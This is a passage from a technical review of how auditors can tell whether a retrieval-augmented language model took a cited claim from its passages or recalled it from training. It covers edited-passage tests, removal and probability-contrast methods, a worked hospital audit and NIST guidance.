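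Without the sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so many of these answers did not test memory. But for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, both models still followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Instructions could reverse the result. In a smaller test of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and they gave the false answer essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude. The false sentence was in the prompt both times, so developers may greatly change how many answers come from memory by adding a line that tells the model to distrust its passages.

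The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. On average, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time. For Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question alone shifted that rate by up to 95 percentage points.

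Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models tended to keep the remembered answer more often, as Abbas and colleagues had found within the Qwen family. But when Fouilhé and colleagues tested the models without conflicting information, some of the smaller ones could not name the author of any book in the test, so their low rates of recall partly reflect missing knowledge. When the experimenters replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer. Retrieved passages may therefore override remembered answers more often than a single contradicting sentence does.

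The rate at which a model answers from memory despite a conflicting passage can vary widely between experiments. Qwen2.5-14B kept the original fact in 13.3% of decided claims in the edited-passage test. But in *When Context Misleads* (2026), it answered 42.0% of the questions in one dataset correctly when given a misleading passage, compared with 91.5% without a passage. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could answer from memory. When given a wrong passage, the model answered 20% to 32% of them correctly, depending on the type of question. In the edited-passage test, it kept its answer for only 13.2% of the claims it could answer from memory.

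All of these experiments leave most of the surrounding information familiar to the model. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced every name and number in 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles and asked nine models questions about the altered text. When the models got a reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer from the original article only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates above. They are also unsurprisingly low, because a question about an invented person contains little to prompt recall of the real one.

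Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half, and partly recovered as they replaced the rest. This suggests that models follow a document less reliably when it mixes familiar and false details. Changing one date in an otherwise familiar passage creates such a mixture, so the edited-passage test may cause more recall than a document about an unfamiliar subject would.

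### When the passage and memory agree

The edited-passage test shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two conflict, but not which it used for its original answer, when they agreed. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes what they measure better than provenance does.

The test can misclassify both derived and recalled claims. The model may originally have taken 1037 from the passage about the Seljuk Empire and relied on memory only when the passage gave the absurd year 1866, in which case the test would wrongly classify the claim as recalled. The test would also wrongly classify the claim that the iPhone came out in 2007 as derived if the model originally recalled that year and switched only when the passages said 1967.

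The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this leaves open. Leaving out the one answer that objected to its source, the model had 425 decided claims:

| Could it produce the original number without passages? | Followed the edit | Kept the original number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 191 | 29 |
| No | 199 | 6 |

The 199 claims that the model could not produce alone, and that changed with the passages, very probably came from the passages in the original run too. For the other 191 claims that changed, the original number could have come from memory or the passages. If the model had recalled all of these, as well as the 35 claims that kept the original number, the true share of recalled claims would be 53% rather than 8.2%. If it had originally taken all 226 from the passages, and kept the number in the 35 only because it resisted the edits, the true share would be zero. Both extremes are unlikely,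 but the test alone cannot determine where the true share lies between them.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a review of several experiments, reports that real passages rarely contradict what a model learned in training. Models often followed the context in claim verification, where conflicts were more common, and relied more on memory in common-sense questions, where conflicts were less common. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that agreement makes models rely on memory. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that follows an edited passage also used the original.

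## Tests that bear on causal grounding, and what each leaves open

A test of causal grounding must show whether a model copied the Eiffel Tower's opening year from the passage or recalled it, which requires information about the model itself. An auditor can get this information by rerunning the model without the passage or with a different one, or by examining its internal state.

Unlike the edited-passage test, the tests below don't require anyone to write false facts.

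| Test | Input to the model | Computation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book run | The question alone | Compare the new answer with the claim | Whether the model can produce the claim alone |
| Removal | The question with some passages missing | Measure how far the claim's probability falls | A score for each passage |
| Probability contrast | The question with all passages, then with none | Measure how the probability of a word or sentence changes | A score for each word or sentence |
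| Reading internals | The question with passages, and sometimes without | Trace influence through the model, or classify its internal states | Influential passages, or a predicted origin |

### Closed-book runs

In a closed-book run, the auditor asks the same model the same question without the source passages and checks whether the claim appears in the answer. This also works on commercial models, because it requires only the model's text output.

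If a model can't produce a claim without the passages, the passages probably supplied it. In the edited-passage experiment, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 6 of the 205 numbers that it could not produce alone. Failure to produce a claim alone isn't proof, though, because a passage can remind a model of something it would not otherwise have recalled.

A successful closed-book run is much weaker evidence. Abbas and colleagues report that their six models produced the number without passages for 33% to 84% of recalled claims and 10% to 60% of derived ones. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 83% and 49%, a likelihood ratio of 1.7 in favour of recall, so a successful run raises the probability that this model recalled a claim from 8.2% to only 13.2%. A model that can produce the number without the passages may still have used them when it had them.

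### Removing passages

Removal tests delete part of the context and measure how much less likely the original claim becomes. If *c* is the claim, *q* the question, *D* the set of retrieved passages and *d* one of them, then

drop(*d*) = log P(*c* | *q*, *D*) − log P(*c* | *q*, *D* without *d*).

Suppose the model gives the claim a probability of 0.9 with all the passages and 0.3 without *d*. The log-probability drops by log 3, or about 1.1. If another passage contains the same fact, removing *d* might lower the probability only to 0.88, a log-probability drop of about 0.02.

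Repeating this for every passage is called leave-one-out. It needs a separate run for each source, which becomes expensive when the sources are the sentences of a long document. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the cost by, among other things, using a smaller model to discard some of the sources first. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores from a limited number of runs:

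1. Choose a random subset of the sources and delete the rest.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to its original statement.
3. Repeat this for 32 to 256 subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sources were present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sources matter.
5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that mainly drove the response.

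ContextCite works well when a single source is responsible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, and the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also expect the method not to attribute an answer to any part of the context if the model answered from memory. This is reasonable, but a low score does not show that the model answered from memory, because a source also gets a low score if the model copied the claim from it and could have found the same fact elsewhere.

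Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables. They covered the location that a benchmark lists as the answer's source, then covered every copy of the fact they had found. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads page images, had answered 29 of the questions correctly. It still answered 86% of those correctly when the listed location was covered, but only 31% when all the copies were.

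Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct under the first mask but not under the second. A test that removes only one location would not have detected that these answers depended on the document. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with copies, but copies are common in retrieved material because retrievers select passages on the same subject. In a second benchmark, which supplies 15 retrieved candidates per question, 52% of questions had a fact that more than one candidate supported.

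ContextCite had the same problem. When a copy was present, the listed block of text scored about a third of what it otherwise would have, because the method split the credit among the copies. Removing all the copies together avoids this, but it can't show which copy the model read or remove the copy in the model's memory.

Other removal methods differ mainly in how they measure the change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time and use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for all possible next words change. Their method found the sentence that the dataset lists as evidence for the answer more often than ContextCite did, but this does not show that the model took its answer from that sentence.

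### Comparing probabilities with and without passages

A probability contrast removes all the passages at once and can focus on a single word, such as the year in a claim. If *w* is that word, the contrast is

contrast(*w*) = log P(*w* | *q*, *D*, earlier words) − log P(*w* | *q*, earlier words).

The auditor gives the model its own finished answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and records the probability of *w* each time. Suppose the passages raise the probability of an obscure year from 0.02 to 0.95. The contrast is 3.9, and the passages almost certainly supplied the year. If they raise the probability of a famous year from 0.90 to 0.97, the contrast is 0.07. The model may have recalled the year, but the contrast would be just as low if the model could have recalled it and copied it from the passage instead.

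*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) applies the contrast to whole answers, leaving out words that appear in the question and words such as "and". The score runs from −1 to 1. For the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", a passage about the biochemist's work on protein design scored 0.91, and a passage about a footballer with the same name scored −0.94.

A contrast is evidence of provenance only if the probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer. ConSens normally takes them from a separate small model, Llama 3.2 1B, even when ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote the answer. If the small model has not memorised a fact that GPT-4o has, ConSens can give a recalled answer a high score. Used this way, ConSens would also give both Eiffel Tower models the same score, as a support scorer would, because it receives the same texts from each.

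The validation results for ConSens don't show whether it detects that a model used a source or only that the source supports the answer. ConSens distinguished answers written with a Wikipedia page from answers written without one, with an AUROC of 0.92, but a language-model judge that checked only support also scored 0.92. Both tests used the Ragas questions about events after ChatGPT's training data ended, so few of the answers could have been both recalled from training and supported by the page.

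### Reading the model's internals

Some methods examine how the passages influence the model's internal computation. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, MIRAGE, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. MIRAGE first compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the passages and selects the answer words where they differ most. For each of these words, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the passages. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, to find the passage words that most favoured the actual word over the alternative. It cites the documents that contain those passage words.

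Suppose a model answers that the Orlen Bridge opened in 1931 but would have written 1929 without the passages. MIRAGE tries to identify the text that favoured 1931 over 1929. If the model would have written 1931 anyway, there are no differing answers to compare, so MIRAGE, like the probability contrast, cannot show whether the model used the passages.

One version of MIRAGE selects words whose shift is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. Because this threshold is relative, this version will usually select some words even if the passages barely affected any of them.

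Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE against human judgements of support, because those were the labels available. The best version agreed with people in 86.7% of cases, compared with 84.2% for an NLI model that received machine-translated text. If a model recalled an answer that a retrieved document happened to support, MIRAGE would be correct to cite nothing, but this test would count that as an error.

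Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an answer's origin from the generating model's internal values. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models false statements such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" and asked them to complete a sentence about the same fact. They labelled the answer as coming from the context if the model answered "Japan", and from memory if it gave the same answer as it had without the false statement. Their best probe was right 87% of the time on types of relation it had not seen in training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

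All of these examples contained a conflict between the context and the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such labels confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. This is a serious objection for RAG, where passages usually agree with the model's memory. A probe might have learned to detect the model's resistance to a false statement, which would be of little use when the statement is true.

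*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal values for documents from its training data with those for documents it has not seen. The comparison can show that the two groups differ on average, but not whether a particular answer came from the context or from memory, because a model can still read a document in its context that it also trained on. The paper calls for examples in which experimenters control the source of the answer.

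### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims their edited-passage test had labelled derived or recalled. Besides the methods above, they included necessity, which measures how much a claim's probability falls without the cited passages, and sufficiency, which measures how much of that probability remains with only those passages. They also included *TrustMargin* (2026), which chooses between a closed-book answer and a retrieval-based one.

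| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC, six models | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in entropy | Contrast at the disputed number | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Contrast at the disputed number | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| ConSens | Contrast over the sentence | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Sentence likelihood | Contrast over the sentence | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Sufficiency | Effect of particular passages | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
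| Leave-one-out, sum of drops | Effect of particular passages | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| Leave-one-out, largest drop | Effect of particular passages | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Necessity | Effect of particular passages | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| NLI | Support | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
| *TrustMargin* | Preference between two answers | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, so it is low when the model is confident. The two contrasts at the disputed number did about equally well. They probably beat the sentence-level methods because only one of the roughly dozen tokens in a sentence contains the number, so averaging over the sentence weakens the signal. The gain over sentence likelihood was statistically significant on three of the six models.

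The means include Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only six recalled claims. Without it, the top two methods both average about 0.77 and remain clearly ahead. The near-chance NLI score, also reported in the previous section, reflects a weak checker.

Abbas and colleagues reimplemented the quantity each attribution method computes rather than running the published systems, except for ContextCite, which they ran separately on Qwen2.5-7B. ContextCite's AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing, and leave-one-out reached 0.541 on the same claims. They did not test MIRAGE or any other method that uses a model's internal states, so such methods may do better than the ones in the table.

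The best scores also depend on knowing which number to examine. In ordinary use, a detector would have to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers averaged 3.8 candidate numbers, this lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. The detector picked the disputed number first in 51.3% of answers, about twice the rate expected by chance.

### Knowing a fact and using that knowledge

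The best signal falls short because it mostly measures whether the model knew the fact. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show this if the contrast is split into its two runs:

| Measurement at the disputed number | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy without passages | 0.778 |
| Entropy with passages | 0.501 |
| Change in entropy between the two | 0.776 |

The run with passages added no information, because once a supporting passage is in the prompt, the model is confident about the number whether it is copying or recalling it. The pattern was similar for the other models, except the smallest. The contrast is therefore close to a closed-book run that returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no.

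Models often follow the passage even when they can produce the fact without it. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 191 of the 220 claims whose number it could produce alone. Flagging all 220 as recalled would catch 29 of the 35 recalled claims, but 87% of the flags would be wrong according to the labels. The AUROC of the change in entropy fell to 0.651 among these 220 claims. It was 0.812 among the claims whose number the model could not produce alone, though only six of those were recalled.

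Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the labels count a claim as derived even if the model first recalled it and switched only after the edit. The comparison therefore can't show how well any of these methods would identify where the first answer came from when the passage and memory agreed.

### When flagging claims is worthwhile

A developer might use such a detector to warn readers that a claim may not come from its cited passage. Whether this helps depends on the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Let the cost of a false flag be 1 and the cost of missing a recalled claim be *c*. A correct flag saves *c*, and a false flag costs 1. If the detector flags a share *b* of all claims with precision *p*, the average gain per claim is

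*b* × [*pc* − (1 − *p*)] = *b* × [*p*(1 + *c*) − 1].

This is positive only if *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false flag, a precision above 25% is enough.

Even these levels are hard to reach when recalled claims are rare. Suppose a detector catches half of the recalled claims and wrongly flags 15% of the derived ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.78. If 8.2% of claims are recalled, as for Qwen2.5-7B, only 23% of the detector's flags are correct.

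The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. For every model, more than half of the flags were wrong, so flagging was not worthwhile if a false flag was as bad as a missed recalled claim. Qwen2.5-14B's precision was this high partly because recalled claims made up 20% of its data, a high share that resulted from leaving out answers that objected to their sources.

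They conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on, but this depends on how much worse they assume it is to miss a recalled claim than to raise a false flag. At a precision of 0.45, flagging is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.22 times as bad as a false flag. This seems a modest requirement, since a false flag only leads a reader to check a sound citation. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging lowered the weighted error total by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7.4% for the other models and not at all for three of them.

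The largest saving was 46%, again for Qwen2.5-14B, at a ratio of five to one and with 35% of its claims flagged. Flagging every claim at that ratio would already save 20%, because one claim in five was recalled. The detector saves more, but readers would still have to check about a third of the claims, and most of the flags would be false.

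## What an audit may conclude from a support score

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true has little need to know where the model got it. If a reliable passage gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, the reader can confirm the year there, whether the model copied it from the passage or learned it in training. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) take this view in *Citation Failure in LLMs*. They want citations to let users verify an answer quickly, and they state that the goal is corroborative attribution.

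One of their baselines shows that a citation can help a reader check an answer without any link to how the answer arose. They gave Dragon, a search model, a question and its correct answer and had it pick the evidence out of 20 documents. On SQuAD, where each question needs one Wikipedia paragraph, Dragon found 99.5% of the evidence. A reader could check the answer with that evidence, even though Dragon's choice reveals nothing about provenance because Dragon had no part in writing the answer. On MuSiQue, where the reader has to combine two to four paragraphs, Dragon found only 70.4% of the evidence, and Qwen3-32B found 73.8% for the questions it answered correctly. Readers of such answers often lack some of the evidence they need, so a developer with a limited budget may do more good by improving support than by measuring provenance.

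Textual support is enough for a reader who has one answer, a reliable source and the time to open it. But evidence that a model used its source can't replace support. A model that dates the iPhone to 1967 because its passage gives that date has used its source and misinformed its reader.

Wallat and colleagues reply that checking a claim against its source may not be enough in law and medicine, where the documents are complex. They want systems to guarantee that the model used the cited documents, so that users can judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. This reply is incomplete, because a model can use a credible document and still misstate what it says. They also acknowledge that measuring how misleading citations affect readers' trust would require a user study, which they did not run.

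Auditors rarely care about just one answer. They want to know how a system will behave when its documents change, or how much its search component contributes, and for these questions it matters whether the model's answers came from the documents.

### When a source changes

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant states a drug dose correctly and cites the current guideline. Its support score is the same whether the model took the dose from the guideline or recalled it from training. If the publisher then lowers the dose and the hospital replaces the document, a model that used the guideline will probably give the new dose, but one that relied on recall may keep giving the old one.

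After the change, an accurate scorer will reject the old dose if it compares the claim only with the new guideline. But the collection may still contain the earlier version, or another document that quotes it. The assistant can then cite a passage that gives the old dose, and the scorer will accept the outdated claim.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested models in a similar situation in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). They collected 1,709 changes in recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines, and for each change gave 14 models the earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with two clinicians on 85% to 99% of a sample of 300, depending on the criterion.

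| Model | Recognised the change | Fully incorporated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 77.9% |

Of the 144 answers that the clinicians judged incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong, while some only left out a detail. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers.

A scorer that compares each claim with everything in the prompt, as Ragas does, could mark this outdated content as supported, because the prompt included the earlier recommendation. The experiment also doesn't show that the model recalled the old advice from training, since it could have copied it from the prompt. Zeng and colleagues also ran the models closed-book and with only the earlier recommendation, but giving them the updated guideline without the earlier text would come closer to showing whether the old advice came from memory.

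When a publisher withdraws a document altogether, no new text contradicts the old claim. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles, so they seem to treat most articles as valid by default. An operator who deletes a retracted paper from a collection therefore can't rely on the model to treat that paper as invalid.

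Thelwall did not test whether the models repeat the retracted findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered confidently without properly accounting for a later correction or retraction. This example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

Similarly, in Prior and colleagues' legal test, about a quarter of ChatGPT-5.1's answers fell short of full marks for applying the correct version of the law, even with retrieved statutes. The cause could be failed retrieval, misreading or reliance on memory, and a support score would not distinguish between them.

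### When an operator promises an approved collection

A company may tell its customers that its assistant answers only from documents its lawyers have approved. If the assistant gets a support score of 95%, the approved documents support 95% of its claims. The model may still have recalled many of those claims from memory, and it may also answer from memory when the documents don't cover a question.

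Developers who promise that a model will use only approved documents usually try to keep that promise by instructing it to use only the supplied passages. Given this instruction, the models Khan and Bhuyan tested declined between 15% and 52% of questions, which suggests that they followed it at least some of the time. But planted words still changed some of the citations, so the citations are poor evidence of which approved document the model used.

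Jeripity Venkata's results are more encouraging for the company, because commercial models followed a similar instruction almost every time. But his documents always contained an answer, so the test doesn't show what a model does when the collection has none.

To test this, an auditor can ask questions that no approved document answers but that the model answers correctly when it is given no documents. The assistant should decline all of them. The company also has to define which claims its promise covers, because a model needs knowledge from training even to read a document.

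Wallat and colleagues propose that when a system answers from memory, it should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would be more honest, but without the citation readers would lose a passage they could use to check the claim, and current detectors are too inaccurate to apply the label reliably. It would be simpler to keep the citation and change its wording. After an accurate support check, an interface can truthfully call a passage "supporting evidence", but calling it the "source of this answer" would be a claim about where the answer came from.

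### When retrieval gets the credit

A company that pays for a search component will want to know how much it improves the model's answers. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) measured this on the 512 questions of MedChangeQA, a dataset for testing outdated medical knowledge. For each question, the experimenters searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and added the abstract of the top result to the prompt. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. Subtracting the reported gains from the scores with an abstract gives the scores without one.

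| Model | Without an abstract | With an abstract | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 |
| Mistral | 33.7 | 39.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 34.1 | 38.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen | 26.0 | 42.2 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek | 32.2 | 35.4 | 3.2 |

GPT-4o and Mistral look equally good with the abstract, but GPT-4o gained more from it. DeepSeek reached nine-tenths of its score without any retrieval. Someone who saw only the middle column would credit the search component with much that the models could already do.

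The gain doesn't measure how often a model used the abstract, because copying an answer the model would have given anyway adds nothing to the score. A small gain can also mean the search returned an unhelpful abstract.

*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) includes the necessary comparison, using clinical questions that guidelines don't cover. It first tests six general-purpose and three medical models answering from memory, then tests answers with retrieved case reports.

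### When a passage seems to confirm the model

A cited claim may have one source or two independent ones, depending on where the model got it. If the model copied the claim from the passage, the passage is the only source. If the model recalled it from a different text in its training data, there may be two. If it recalled the claim from a copy of the cited article, there is only one.

To see how much this matters, suppose that an article is wrong about such facts 5% of the time. A claim that rests on the article alone then has a 5% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that the model learned the fact from an independent text with the same error rate, and that two wrong texts give the same wrong answer one time in ten. If the texts agree, the chance that both are wrong is

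0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.03%.

A reader who mistakes one source for two would be far too confident. Auditors can rarely find out which training text a model's memory came from, so they should count only the documents they can inspect.

Several passages may come from one source. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions that Khan and Bhuyan used, all five retrieved passages came from a single document, so an answer could cite all five and still have no independent confirmation.

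### What each audit question requires

The last column of this table gives the strongest claim an auditor could make from a support score alone, assuming the scorer is accurate.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | Sentence that a support score alone justifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a reader check this claim? | A support check on the cited passage | "The cited passage supports the claim." |
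| Is the claim true? | Support, and evidence that the passage is right | "The claim is true if the passage is." |
| Could the model have produced the claim alone? | A closed-book run | "The model's claim agrees with a passage." |
| Will the answer change when the source does? | An edited-passage test, or a real revision of the source | "The claim agrees with this version of the source." |
| Does the assistant use only approved documents? | Questions that the documents don't answer, and edited-passage tests | "The approved documents support this claim." |
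| What does retrieval add? | The same questions with and without retrieval | "This share of the claims made with retrieval has support." |
| Does the passage independently confirm what the model knew? | The origin of both the passage and the memory | "One document supports the claim." |
| Did the passage produce this claim, when the model also knew the fact? | No test covered here settles this reliably | "The passage could have supplied the claim." |

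### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor examines a hospital assistant that answers questions from treatment guidelines. A support scorer passes 1,900 of 2,000 sampled claims, or 95%. The auditor then selects 500 claims, each from a different question. For each claim, the auditor changes a value in the passages and asks the question again. The result is clear for 400 claims. The assistant gives the new value for 370 of these and keeps the old value for the other 30, or 7.5% of the clear results.

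The auditor calculates a 95% Wilson interval, the method that Abbas and colleagues use for their rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of decided claims and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.075 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from 5.3% to 10.5%. It accounts for sampling error but not for the 100 undecided cases. The rate among all 500 claims would be 6% if the assistant had recalled none of those cases, and 26% if it had recalled all of them.

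A closed-book run adds useful detail. Suppose it gives these results for the 400 decided claims:

| Could the model produce the old value alone? | Gave the new value | Kept the old value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 160 | 24 |
| No | 210 | 6 |

For 210 of the 400 claims (52.5%), both tests suggest that the original value came from the guidelines. For another 160, the assistant follows a guideline that contradicts its memory, but the original value could have come from either the guideline or its memory.

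The auditor also needs to know how accurate the scorer is. Suppose that a check by hand shows that it passes 99% of supported claims and 50% of unsupported ones. The share of claims that really have support is then

(0.95 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) ≈ 92%.

The next table shows which statements these results would justify.

| Statement | Justified? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The scorer passed 95% of the sampled claims." | Yes | The auditor measured this directly. |
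| "After an edit, the assistant kept the old value in 7.5% of decided cases (95% interval 5.3% to 10.5%). Another 100 of the 500 cases were undecided." | Yes | This gives the test, the result and the missing cases. |
| "95% of the claims come from the guidelines." | No | Claims recalled from memory can also pass. |
| "92.5% of the claims come from the guidelines." | No | The assistant may have recalled a value and switched only when the passage contradicted it. |
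| "7.5% of the claims come from memory." | No | The assistant may have used the original passage and rejected the edit. |
| "At least 87.5% of the claims have support and come from the guidelines." | No | This subtracts a rate for edited passages from a rate for original ones. |
| "The assistant will adopt 92.5% of future guideline changes." | No | The test changed single values, and real revisions can be more complex. |

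The hospital would probably most like to make the last of these statements, but Zeng and colleagues give a reason for caution. They found that Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when a revision changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, compared with 3.0% when the revision added a new recommendation. An audit that edits only numbers would miss this kind of failure.

### Designing the tests

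An auditor should sample well-known and obscure facts separately, because the mix can determine the result. With Qwen2.5-7B's rates of 13.2% for values it could produce alone and 2.9% for the others, a sample with 80% well-known facts would give 11.1%, and one with 20% would give 5.0%. A closed-book run sorts the facts better than guessing how famous they are.

Edits have to cover every place where the value appears, including titles, tables, captions and duplicate documents. Abbas and colleagues originally missed the titles. Edits also have to cover clues that reveal the old value, such as a daily dose printed beside the dose per tablet. Editing a copy of the collection is safest, so that no patient or customer receives a false value.

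The auditor also needs an unedited control, made by asking the question again with the original passages, because many commercial systems vary their answers from run to run. If an assistant leaves out the value in 15% of unedited runs, that variation alone could explain the same share of undecided cases after an edit. In Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, the four words they had selected reappeared in only 60% to 74% of answers when nothing was planted. They advise reporting the unedited baseline and demonstrating that it is zero instead of assuming so.

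An audit report should include the undecided cases and the reasons they were undecided. Abbas and colleagues found that the answer contained both values in 58% of the undecided cases for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 16% for the 7B model. A hospital may want an answer that gives both values and warns of a conflict, but it may have no use for one that gives neither.

Where possible, auditors should use documents newer than the model's training data, because the model can't have memorized the new information in them. Real amendments are especially useful because the auditor doesn't have to invent anything, and the new value is plausible enough that the model shouldn't reject it as impossible.

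Claims from the same answer shouldn't count as independent evidence, since they share a question and a set of passages. Khan and Bhuyan therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole questions. In the invented audit, suppose the 400 claims came from 200 questions, with two claims each and a correlation of 0.5 between the results in each pair. They would provide only as much information as about 267 independent claims, and the interval would widen to between 4.9% and 11.3%.

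The choice of false value adds further uncertainty. Abbas and colleagues drew only one false value per claim, so their intervals do not include this uncertainty. An auditor can repeat part of the test with different false values and edits of different sizes.

Estimating the rate from a detector's scores, without making the edits, can produce large errors. Abbas and colleagues fitted two overlapping groups to the scores without labels and greatly overestimated the rate. With 150 labelled claims, the estimate was still off by 4.2 percentage points, more than half of the 7.5% in the invented audit.

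Finally, the auditor should choose the prompt, the main measure and the rules for labelling answers before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could decide afterwards whether answers that report both values count as recalled, and that choice alone can change the rate several-fold. Khan and Bhuyan put their main outcome in writing before they scored any answers.

### What official guidance asks auditors to check

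*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, is a profile of generative AI risks published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is a companion to the agency's voluntary general framework for managing AI risks. The profile suggests actions, each with its own code, and several of them concern systems that answer from documents.

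| Suggested action | Does it reach the provenance of a claim? |
| --- | --- |
| Review and verify the sources and citations in a system's outputs (MS-2.5-003) | Not necessarily. Checking that a citation exists and supports the claim would seem to satisfy it. |
| Verify that the data used for retrieval is grounded (MS-2.5-005) | No. It concerns the documents, not what the model does with them. |
| Consider a model's baseline performance when choosing it for use with retrieval (MS-2.3-001) | Partly. A closed-book run would provide such a baseline. |
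| Apply and document explanation methods such as counterfactual prompts and occlusion (MS-2.9-001) | It can, if the auditor applies these methods to cited claims. |
| Show that each metric captures the concept it is meant to measure (MS-2.13-001) | Indirectly. A support score would fail as a measure of provenance. |

The fourth action comes closest to testing whether a model used its source. A counterfactual prompt changes part of the input to see how the output responds, as an edited-passage test does, and occlusion hides part of the input, as a removal test does. But NIST does not connect these methods with citations, so a developer could follow its advice on both citations and explanations without testing whether a cited passage influenced an answer.

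NIST uses the word "provenance" mostly in the phrase "content provenance", which refers to the origin and history of digital content. Tools such as watermarks and digital signatures help to establish this. A watermark could show that a model wrote an answer, but not whether the model took a claim in that answer from a guideline or from memory.

Evaluation products help little more, because the faithfulness scores in Ragas and DeepEval measure only support or the absence of contradiction. An auditor who reports such a score as evidence of where claims came from would not be following NIST's advice on metrics. That advice also calls for modeling each metric's measurement errors, as the invented audit does in a simple way when it corrects 95% to 92%.

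NIST's framework also calls for risks that auditors will not or cannot measure to be properly documented. In the hospital's case, the auditor would have to list the 160 claims where the assistant followed the edit but could also produce the original value from memory.
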